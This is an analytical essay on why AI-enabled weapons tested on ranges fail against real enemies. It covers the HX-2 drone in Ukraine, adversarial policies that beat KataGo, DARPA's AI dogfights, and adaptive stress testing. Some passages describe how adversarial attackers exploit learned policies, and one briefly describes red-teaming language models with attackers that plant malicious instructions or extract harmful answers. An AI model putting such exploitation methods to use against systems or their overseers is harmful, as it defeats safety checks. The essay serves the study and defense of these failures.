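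The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, uses AI to find targets and flies to them by itself once an operator confirms them. According to ECCI, a European research center, Helsing says the drone hit "close to or at 100 percent" of its targets in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. A Ukrainian document given to the German defense ministry recorded five hits in 14 combat missions, or 36 percent.

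Fourteen missions are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the trials were not representative of combat in Ukraine. If the drone's hit rate there had been 90 percent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 independent missions would have been about 1 in 800,000.

Russian forces apparently caused few of these failures. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarizes reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, attributes most of them to the drone itself, including unstable video and a limited ability to pick up targets. Bloomberg's sources also described trouble at take-off and said some AI components were missing. Ukraine had paused further orders, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). Helsing rejected several of these claims, including the high failure rate at take-off. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing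 drones after test problems* (2026), the company called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging and said it was too early to judge the drone.

Later evidence is more favorable, though mixed. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk launch an HX-2 after its motor at first would not start. The crew abandoned that flight because clouds made navigation difficult, but hit a truck on its next mission. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to constantly changing Russian electronic warfare. The unit's senior sergeant said Helsing's previous model had also done badly at first but, after changes, had hit more than half its targets in the area.

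The HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, according to RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Helsing had had months to improve the drone by then, but the exercise involved no Russian forces, so the result doesn't show how much Helsing has narrowed the gap between test and combat performance. Some Ukrainian soldiers have reported a hit rate of about 80 percent to a state-owned outlet, and Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reports rising demand from Ukrainian units. Germany plans to start receiving attack drones by the end of 2026, after two variants passed live-fire trials in November, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The HX-2's first months in Ukraine are a reason to treat those trials as only a first step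 in validating the drones.

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, where they struggled with Russian jamming and the terrain, according to DroneXL (2025). An updated version followed in late 2023, according to The Defense Post. Two of the company's Altius attack drones crashed in American tests in 2025, but the type later hit every target in live-fire tests in Taiwan, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026). Neither the American nor the Taiwanese tests involved an enemy. Anduril says failures are part of how it tests, which is reasonable as long as they happen before soldiers depend on the drone.

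Shield AI, another American company, spent eight months changing its V-BAT reconnaissance drone before it passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024. The company says the drone flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified over 200 Russian targets (Fortune, 2025). Its testers were people who faced Russian jammers every day, and the company could fix the problems they found before the drone flew in combat.

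### Israel and the SA-6

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria used a mobile Soviet air-defense missile, the SA-6, in combat for the first time. Israel knew they had it, but its mostly American jammers were designed for older Soviet missiles, and its aircraft could not reliably detect or jam the continuous radar signal that guided the SA-6. Pilots who dived to escape it came within range of anti-aircraft guns.

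Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat fleet, mostly to ground-based missiles and guns. On the second day, it relied on outdated information about the locations of the Syrian missile batteries when it attacked them. It lost six Phantom fighters and destroyed one battery.

Nine years later, on June 9, 1982, Israel attacked about 19 Syrian batteries, most of them SA-6s, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It destroyed most of the batteries within hours and, by most accounts, lost no aircraft to them. Syrian fighters came up to defend the batteries, and Israel shot down more than 80 of the fighters over the next few days.

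The Israelis had studied the real system instead of a stand-in, and had learned how its crews would react as well as how the missile worked. Syria had moved batteries into the valley in 1981 and left many of them in the same places. Small Israeli drones photographed them and recorded their radar signals, and Israeli pilots practiced against mock sites in the desert. On the day of the attack, decoy drones imitated incoming aircraft. The Syrian crews switched on their radars, which showed the Israelis where to aim, and emptied launchers by firing at the decoys.

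Israel's preparation worked partly because the Syrians changed so little. If they had moved their batteries every few days and kept their radars off until the last moment, a year of recordings would have been much less useful. The 1973 war had also been a misleading test for the Syrians. Their missiles did well against the Israeli air force then, but it had adapted to them by 1982.

### Which failures could tests have caught?

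| Failure | The enemy's part in it | A test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow against turning fighters | Known behavior, left out of tests | Small targets that fly low and maneuver |
| Sparrow misfires and worn parts | None | Firings after weeks of ordinary service |
| Patriot firing at debris | An accident of Iraqi engineering | Targets that break up, or carry decoys |
| Patriot's timing error | None | Leaving the system on for several days |
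| Excalibur and Ghost under jamming | Known countermeasure, underestimated | Stronger and more varied jamming |
| Most early HX-2 failures | Reportedly little | Launches by front-line crews in poor weather |
| Israeli jammers against the SA-6 | A new signal from a known missile | None without a recording or a captured radar |

Only the last of these failures clearly depended on information that testers lacked. The Excalibur failure may partly have done so too, because public accounts don't establish whether Russia used new techniques or just more jammers. Tougher tests would have exposed several of the failures even without enemy equipment. For a developer with a limited budget, endurance runs and trials with ordinary soldiers are probably better value than a more detailed threat model, at least until the weapon passes those tests.

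A test with decoys might have revealed Patriot's weakness before 1991, even though nobody foresaw that the missiles it faced would break up in flight. Testers would have struggled to justify a target that fell apart, because an enemy had no obvious reason to build one. But decoys are among the oldest countermeasures to missile defense, and they affect a radar much as debris does. Testers could not have used a similar substitute for the SA-6, because a jammer has to match a particular signal.

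### Unreported successes and the wrong targets

These cases cannot show how often weapons fail when first used against an enemy. Nobody has a reason to hold a hearing or leak a document about a missile that works as well in war as it did on the range. V-BAT and the GBU-39 are on record largely because they did well where similar weapons had not. Companies bias the record the other way by publicizing their successes. A fair estimate would need a complete list of weapons with their test and combat results, and the Pentagon has made such a list harder to compile by restricting its operational test reports.

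Nearly all these figures also measure lost effectiveness. Excalibur's fall from 50 to 10 percent does not measure whether the shell became more dangerous to civilians. None of these episodes started a war or unexpectedly widened one.

Patriot comes closest to showing how unintended force can arise. In 1991 it launched dozens of interceptors at debris because of how its software responded to an accidental result of Iraqi engineering. Shooting at the debris did no harm, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Neither shootdown would have lowered Patriot's success rate against Iraqi missiles.

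## Why can learned behavior fail against an unfamiliar opponent?

Engineers wrote the rules in Patriot's software, but developers of newer weapons often train the control policy on labeled images or simulated fights. A trained policy can fail when conditions change in ways that a person would barely notice. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

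*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious danger, in which developers train a weapon on data from many climates but field-test it only in temperate Europe. Adjustments that improve its results in those tests may make it worse in the tropics, and the developers won't notice because they never test it there.

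Testers can deal with this kind of shift by taking the weapon to a desert. They have a harder problem when an enemy chooses the conditions. Let *p(x)* be the share of test encounters of type *x*, and *f(x)* the chance that the policy fails in them. Then

average failure rate in the test = Σ *p(x)f(x)*

failure rate against an enemy who can choose *x* = max *f(x)*

Suppose a policy always loses from one kind of position, which comes up in one of every 10,000 test games. This weakness lowers its test score by about 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who can force that position in 90 percent of games will win at least 90 percent of them.

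### A drone with two approaches

In a simple hypothetical case, a drone can attack a ship from high or low, and the ship's defenses can cover only one approach at a time. They shoot the drone down if they are covering the approach it takes, and otherwise it hits the ship. The developer trains the drone against simulated ships that cover the low approach 90 percent of the time.

| Drone's policy | Hit rate against the simulated ships | Hit rate against a ship that knows the policy |
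|---|---|---|
| Always low | 10% | 0% |
| Always high | 90% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

Training for the highest test score produces a drone that always attacks from above. Choosing by coin toss scores 40 points lower in the test, but no enemy can push it below 50 percent. In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the gap between the best result any policy could guarantee and the result this policy guarantees. The drone that always attacks from above has an exploitability of 50 points, which the test score does not measure.

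The developer could instead drop the simulated ships and train the policy by self-play, in which a program practices against copies of itself, but this can also fail. In rock-paper-scissors, a program trained against one that always plays rock learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so a chart of progress would look perfect, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. Under idealized conditions, however, some forms of self-play provably reach a policy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers had also argued that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players of real games like Go.

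### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

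The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. After the researchers patched KataGo to stop it from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The new attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten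 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

Yet the attacker plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. An analyst who ranked KataGo's possible opponents by general ability would have put it near the bottom. Military testers could make the same mistake if they concentrate on a rival's most sophisticated systems.

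### How much access does an attacker need?

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, but they could not read the numbers inside it. An enemy could get this kind of access by capturing a weapon with readable software. An enemy who has only met the weapon in combat has far less access.

The researchers also tested their attacker against two other superhuman programs without giving it access to either. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but higher than one would expect from a player that loses to amateurs.

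People were much better at transferring the attack to other programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings himself. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Separately trained programs therefore shared the weakness, and a person could exploit it in a program that no one had practiced against. An enemy might similarly practice on its own weapon, trained on the same public data or built from the same public network as the weapon it wants to defeat.

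A developer has more access to its own weapon than any enemy is likely to get, so it can train attackers against the weapon without having the enemy's system. In Go, the rules list every legal move and the simulator is exact, but attackers trained against a simulated drone, like other red-team programs, can find only attacks that their simulator allows.

### Three defenses and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. The program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines this defense and tests two more. One alternates between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with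 a transformer, which can relate distant stones directly.

| Defense | Games won by attackers from before the defense | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers achieved these rates even though each defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Every successful attack in that column used some version of the ring. To a human player, the rings look much alike and are about equally hard to defend against. The programs apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

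Attackers kept finding new ways to beat KataGo as its developer added examples of earlier attacks to its training. One attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27 percent when it examined 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. The developer added that attacker's positions to the training in February 2024. An attacker using a larger ring then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network, as shown in the table. Another attacker, which didn't use a ring, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

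*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most promising later result, using a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers. The original ring attacker played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It won 70.44 percent of games against a conventional network and 23.91 percent against the new one. This is a large improvement, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against their network. The transformer in the table lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker but 78 percent to one trained against it, so resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

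KataGo switched to transformers for self-play in August 2026. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but KataGo was already very strong in 2022 and was still vulnerable to an unfamiliar opponent.

### DARPA's dogfights

A Go program can train on the exact game it will play, but a weapon that learns in simulation also has to cope with the move to real hardware. The best-documented military example is Air Combat Evolution, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in close air combat.

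Its opening competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, gave eight teams less than a year to teach software to fly a simulated F-16. In the first round, the teams' programs faced five prepared opponents, as Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. At that stage the programs struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, learned from at least 4 billion training examples. In August 2020 it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

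Heron's program had perfect information in the simulated fights, which real combat never provides, C4ISRNET reported. In a real fight it would have to estimate the other aircraft's position from sensors that the enemy may be jamming. A DARPA commentator said that the program often made a basic error, turning away from its opponent toward where it expected the opponent to go. It recovered because its aim was superb and its opponents took the bait. An opponent who didn't take the bait might have done better, particularly if the program had been aiming with imperfect sensors.

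After four losses, the pilot said that the standard moves were not working and that he would try something different in the last fight, according to Verdict. He lost that one too, but one fight is very little time to find a weakness. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor. The 5–0 result is good evidence that the software could outfly a skilled pilot using familiar tactics under those conditions, but it is almost no evidence of how exploitable the software was.

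In December 2022, programs from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board, though the opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results. Josh Wallin, of the think tank CNAS, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to switch the software off.

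Engineers responded by updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. That averages roughly 5,000 lines per flight, although the changes were probably uneven.

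In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The software began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to head-on attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to disengage the software during these fights. This is compatible with Wallin's account if he was describing earlier flights. Kohler does not give the results of the dogfights, so his account is evidence only about safe flying.

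As with the F-35 simulator, the team could use real flights to correct its model of its own aircraft but not its models of the enemy. The human opponents in 2023 flew an American fighter.

### Opponents that developers have not seen

A common safeguard is to keep some opponents out of training and use them only in the final test. Otherwise, a program's rating may reflect how well it plays against programs similar to it. According to KataGo's training site, KataGo's strength ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only other KataGo networks.

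The best-known version of this safeguard in multi-agent research is Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and expanded the following year to more than 50 simulated worlds. Developers train their agents in one of these worlds, where the agents might share a patch of apples that stop growing back if over-picked, or have to keep a river clean. Testers then mix these agents with unfamiliar ones from a separate "background population". The developers' agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others, and the score is their average reward.

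Testing with unfamiliar agents measures how well learned behavior carries over to them, which a test against copies cannot do. Many of the test worlds also mix cooperation and conflict, so they are closer than a dogfight to a crisis in which both governments want to avoid war. A military version could therefore be useful for studying interaction risk.

But the testers still choose the background population, so it can share their blind spots, as a red-team program can. Its members also aren't trained to beat the agents under test. In the example of the drone and the ship, a tester could use 100 simulated ships that the drone has never met, all of which watch the low approach 90 percent of the time. The drone would again hit 90 percent of them.

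Held-out opponents also become less useful with repeated testing, because developers who see the results, adjust their system and take the test again are gradually training on the held-out set. An independent office could keep the opponents secret and limit the number of attempts. But publishing them would let outside researchers compare systems and find mistakes. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026) calls for an open robustness benchmark for military software between 2027 and 2029. A rival could read an open benchmark and prepare something that isn't in it, so testers would need secret opponents as well.

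### How far does variety help?

Training against many different opponents makes systems harder to beat. The nine-round Go defender beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against it, using less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender's training had used. The new attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The original attacker had won 97 percent against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 positions. The 42 percent attacker in the table needed about 26 percent of the defender's computing.

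So the defense made a successful attack harder, which matters when the enemy has limited time, computing or access. Building the defense also took a lot of computing. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Both Go papers suggest training against a population of strategies as a promising alternative. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that varies the opponent and the surroundings together. This makes sense for weapons because a drone might handle a decoy in open country but be fooled by the same decoy in a town.

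Recent work on language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training models against an attacker that learned at the same time and tried to plant malicious instructions in material the models read. As training went on, the models resisted held-out attacks more reliably, with few setbacks. Learning attackers also produced more robust models than the other attackers in the comparison.

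*CHASE* (2026) reports results from three rounds of a similar process, in which attackers try to get harmful answers from a model. Averaged over five held-out kinds of attack, the model's harm score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third, so the third round brought a smaller improvement than the second. Meanwhile, the attacker used in training got past the defenses more often, with its success rate rising from 51 to 76 percent, but the answers it obtained were less harmful. A developer who counted only successful attacks would have concluded that the defense was getting worse.

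A weapon's developer could not count on the same trade, because a break-in that yields a useless answer does little damage, but one mistaken attack on a bus may be a disaster even if the enemy had to work hard to cause it. New defenses can also become targets. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote successive attacks and defenses for simulated robots over eight generations, and by the fifth, the attacks had begun to target the latest defense. The experiment ran only once for each type of robot, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

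Developers should train weapons against varied opponents, then have a separate team train new attackers against the finished version. The team should report how often those attackers won and how much access and computing they had, so that a reviewer can weigh the result against what intelligence officers know about a particular enemy. For example, the team could report that attackers with a full copy of the software and a month of computing won 4 percent of simulated fights, rather than that the weapon is "robust to unfamiliar opponents."

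## Can automated search find the failures an enemy would cause?

Falsification means searching for a case in which a system breaks a stated requirement. The researchers who trained programs to beat KataGo did this, with "KataGo wins" as the requirement. Engineers who test aircraft and cars usually search for accidents that could happen without an enemy. In a simulator, a program varies the gusts, sensor errors and movements of other traffic until it finds a combination that causes an accident.

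*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the chance that a failure will occur. An enemy instead aims to find a failure it can cause.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing is an automated search for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start with these ingredients:

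- a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings
- a set of disturbances, such as gusts or another pilot's turns, with a model of how likely each one is
- a definition of failure, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other
- a reward, which is the score that the search program tries to maximize

At each step of a simulated run, the program picks a disturbance *x* in the current situation *s*. When the run ends, its score is

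Σ ln *p*(*x* | *s*) + *R* if there was a failure

Σ ln *p*(*x* | *s*) − *d* if there was not

Here *p*(*x* | *s*) is the chance of disturbance *x* in situation *s*. The probabilities of the disturbances in a run multiply, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, so a run made up of likely disturbances loses fewer points. For example, a run with two disturbances that each have a 1 in 100 chance loses 4.6 points for each, or 9.2 in total, the same as a run with one disturbance that has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

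*R* is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure. The miss distance, *d*, measures how close a harmless run came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between two aircraft. It lets the program distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. *R* must be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss. Once the program has found a failure, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one.

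The score does not depend on how bad a failure is. If testers defined failure as "the drone attacks the wrong target", an attack on an empty field would earn the same bonus as an attack on an occupied house, so the testers would need to search for the two separately.

Lee and colleagues used a tree search to choose the disturbances. The program simulates a run, then credits the run's score to every choice in it. On later runs it favors choices that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new point, it chooses at random until the run ends. It needs no access to the code of the system under test. It returns to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and repeating the same random numbers.

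### Near-collisions in ACAS X

The best-known use of the method is on ACAS X, software that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in simulated encounters and counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program controlled the pilots' maneuvers, except that pilots always obeyed the software's instructions after a few seconds.

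| Search | Encounters searched | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| Cases where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 encounters |
| Cases where TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 encounters |

Random sampling, given the same computing time as the tree search, found no near-collisions at all in 100 two-aircraft encounters.

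The 18 percent comes from encounters that began with aircraft likely to come close, and the program then steered the pilots toward danger, so it is not an accident rate. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype's estimated chance of a near-collision was about 1 in 5,700, roughly 20 percent lower than TCAS's.

In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The software then gave all three pilots the same climb rate, and they flew toward each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which arises because the software coordinates aircraft in pairs. It is a civilian example of interaction risk, since no aircraft's software had malfunctioned. The search could find it because the testers had a working copy of every program involved.

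In another failure, which matters more for weapons, two aircraft fly level at different heights, and as they are about to pass, one suddenly accelerates toward the other's altitude. Lee and colleagues call this extremely unlikely, because pilots do not normally fly that way. ACAS X could guard against it by intervening earlier, so they recommend weighing the risk against the additional unnecessary alerts this would cause. This is sensible for airliners, but a hostile drone could make the same maneuver on purpose in every encounter.

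### Searching for the edge of failure

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help military test ranges choose trials for uncrewed vehicles. RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in a scenario greatly changes the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might make an underwater drone run out of battery before it gets home.

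*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes how RAPT chooses which scenarios to simulate. It first simulates some scenarios and fits a statistical model that predicts the drone's score in others. It then simulates more scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and where it has few results nearby, and refits the model. On a test problem with two factors and known boundaries, RAPT found nearly all the boundaries with fewer than half the samples that an evenly spread design needed.

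The search needs many more samples as testers add factors. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) reports that a later version of the search needed 500 samples to cover 90 percent of the boundaries in a problem with two factors, and 12,100 in a similar problem with three. An evenly spread design needed 1,100 and 26,200, so the search used slightly less than half as many samples in both problems.

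In November 2017 the RAPT team took its results to a naval test range at Keyport, in Washington state. It had simulated about 120,000 scenarios but could run only 24 trials in the water, so it chose five pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. Before the trials, the team simulated 2,000 more scenarios around each of its choices and found boundaries that the first search had missed.

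In the water, the currents had almost no relation to the simulator's tide data, and the drone moved at a different speed than in simulation. In two of the five pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team adjusted battery charge or timing. With those changes, the drone showed all the behaviors the team had set out to demonstrate. The weaknesses found in simulation were real, but some appeared under different conditions than the simulator had predicted.

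The team varied 13 factors at Keyport, including the start time, the battery charge and the positions of no-go areas, but none of them described an enemy. RAPT's scenarios can include an adversary, but testers have to specify what it can do. The Department of Defense guidebook lists RAPT among its recommended tools for boundary testing, and warns that such searches need sufficiently representative simulations.

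*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a program that looks for faults in how small drones switch between flight modes. Some of the faults it found had survived months of development and testing. The researchers tried to reproduce six of the faults on real drones, and four appeared again. The other two, which involved the drone's geographic limits and its failsafe, came from differences between the simulator and reality.

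Other work tries to reduce the number of slow simulations. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a quick approximate model to predict where a system will fail and corrects the model as test results come in. This finds failures more efficiently, though a poor initial model can slow the search.

Weapon testers could use these methods too. *White paper* (2026), which proposes ways to transfer civilian research to defense, suggests testing drones with a search tool that engineers have used on automatic car brakes. The tool would look for jamming or spoofing that makes a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. Testers would still have to decide which kinds of jamming to search for first.

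### Likely failures and chosen failures

Suppose a radar-hunting drone can end up attacking the wrong target in only two ways. In the first, a gust of wind coincides with a brief sensor fault. In the second, two transmitters near each other switch on and off in a particular rhythm. Testers run adaptive stress testing with *R* set to 100.

| | Gust and sensor fault | Two transmitters in rhythm |
|---|---|---|
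| Natural chance per mission | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of that chance | −9.2 | −13.8 |
| Score | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Chance per mission if an enemy tries to cause it | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 |

The search finds the gust and the sensor fault, as it was designed to. If the developers fix only that problem, the drone's natural failure rate drops from 101 per million missions to 1 per million, and they could truthfully report a hundredfold improvement. But enemies don't rely on gusts, which they can't cause. One who knows about the rhythm can still buy two transmitters and make the drone attack the wrong target on nine missions out of ten.

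The developers could search again, and in this example they would find the second path next. But a real weapon might have thousands of failures that are more likely to arise by chance than the one an enemy would pick, and the testers' budget could run out before the search reaches that one.

A probability model learned from peacetime recordings will give a rival's wartime reserve mode a probability close to zero, so the search program will either give any path that depends on that mode a very low score or never try it.

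The underlying mistake is to treat an opponent's choice as a random event. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, point out that adversaries act "strategically rather than by chance", so a disturbance stops being rare once an adversary discovers that it works. Testers could estimate how likely the enemy is to use each tactic, but the estimate would be out of date as soon as the enemy learned of a weakness. Searching for the most probable failures nevertheless remains standard. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this using adaptive stress testing, which is reasonable as long as the main danger to a maritime system is the sea rather than an adversary.

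### Cost, limits and variety

Testers can make the search look for failures an enemy would choose, for example by replacing each disturbance's probability with its cost to the enemy. A failure then scores *R* minus the total cost of causing it. In the example, the two transmitters are cheap and the enemy can't produce a gust at any price, so the search returns the rhythm first.

Molina-Markham and colleagues at the research organization MITRE propose a related measure, which is how hard it is to find an attack that works. In their test case, an attacker alters the pattern on a stop sign and tilts or moves it so that an automated car fails to recognize it in time. The car's defense compares the output of two image-recognition programs with a map of where stop signs should be. In 150 rounds of searching, the researchers found no alteration that defeated the defense. Each simulation took about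 an hour. They also tested three altered signs on a real vehicle in a parking lot, and the signs ranked in the same order of effectiveness as in the simulator.

The weakness of this approach is that testers have to guess how hard or risky each attack would be for the enemy, and a wrong guess changes which failure comes first. The researchers' score also penalized alterations that people would notice. That makes sense for a vandal, but an enemy in wartime may not care who sees a decoy. The effort a search took indicates how hard a failure is to find only for attackers who search in a similar way. The person who beat Go programs by studying another attacker's games skipped most of the search.

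Testers could instead ignore both probability and cost, and search for the enemy's best response within fixed limits. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) capped how sharply attacking cars could accelerate and steer, then let them try to cause accidents. They caused accidents in 208 of 630 simulated sequences, which took less than three hours on a single computer. The car under attack used a simple standard driving model, so a better one might have avoided some of the accidents.

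The results depend heavily on the limits set on the simulated enemy's behavior. Limits that are too loose let the search return failures that no design could prevent, such as an oncoming car swerving into the wrong lane at the last moment, while limits that are too tight exclude something the enemy can do. *FREA* (2024) addresses the first problem by allowing attacking cars to create only situations from which the tested car could still escape. Every accident then points to a mistake that engineers might fix. For a weapon, this restriction could hide the worst danger, because an enemy has no reason to leave the weapon a way to escape.

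A search can also aim for many different failures instead of one. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that concentrating on the hardest tasks may expose no failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are.

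A varied search might find both the gust and the rhythm without anyone guessing the enemy's preferences. But testers need a way to measure how different two failures are, and if they choose a poor one, the program could report 50 slightly different gusts as separate failures and miss the transmitters. Developers who receive a long list of failures still need an estimate of probability, cost or harm to decide what to fix first.

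For weapons, searching within limits is probably the best starting point, because an intelligence officer can dispute a stated limit more easily than a penalty hidden in a score. Testers could repeat the search with one enemy jammer, then four, then 16, and report where the failures begin. They should also look for several distinct failures at each level, since a fix for the best attack may not stop another that is almost as effective.

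### When the search finds nothing

The search of ACAS X found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say that, in each case, either no near-collision was reachable from the starting point or the program failed to find one. Their comparison with random sampling shows that an empty result can mislead, because a tester using only random sampling would have found no near-collisions in software where a better search could find them.

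A search that finds no failures is conclusive only if it covers every case in the model. If a drone's scenario has four factors with ten settings each, testers can simulate all 10,000 combinations, but a failure could still occur at values between the settings. Mathematical proof can cover a continuous range, but usually only for a simplified model of the system. With dozens of factors that change from second to second, neither method is likely to cover the whole simulator, so testers should report how they searched and for how long. Molina-Markham and colleagues' 150 rounds, for example, provide evidence about only one kind of attack on one defense, using one search method.

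Even a complete search covers only what is in the simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who always complied, and they left out the early warnings that make pilots more alert. Some of these simplifications make near-collisions look easier to cause, and others harder.

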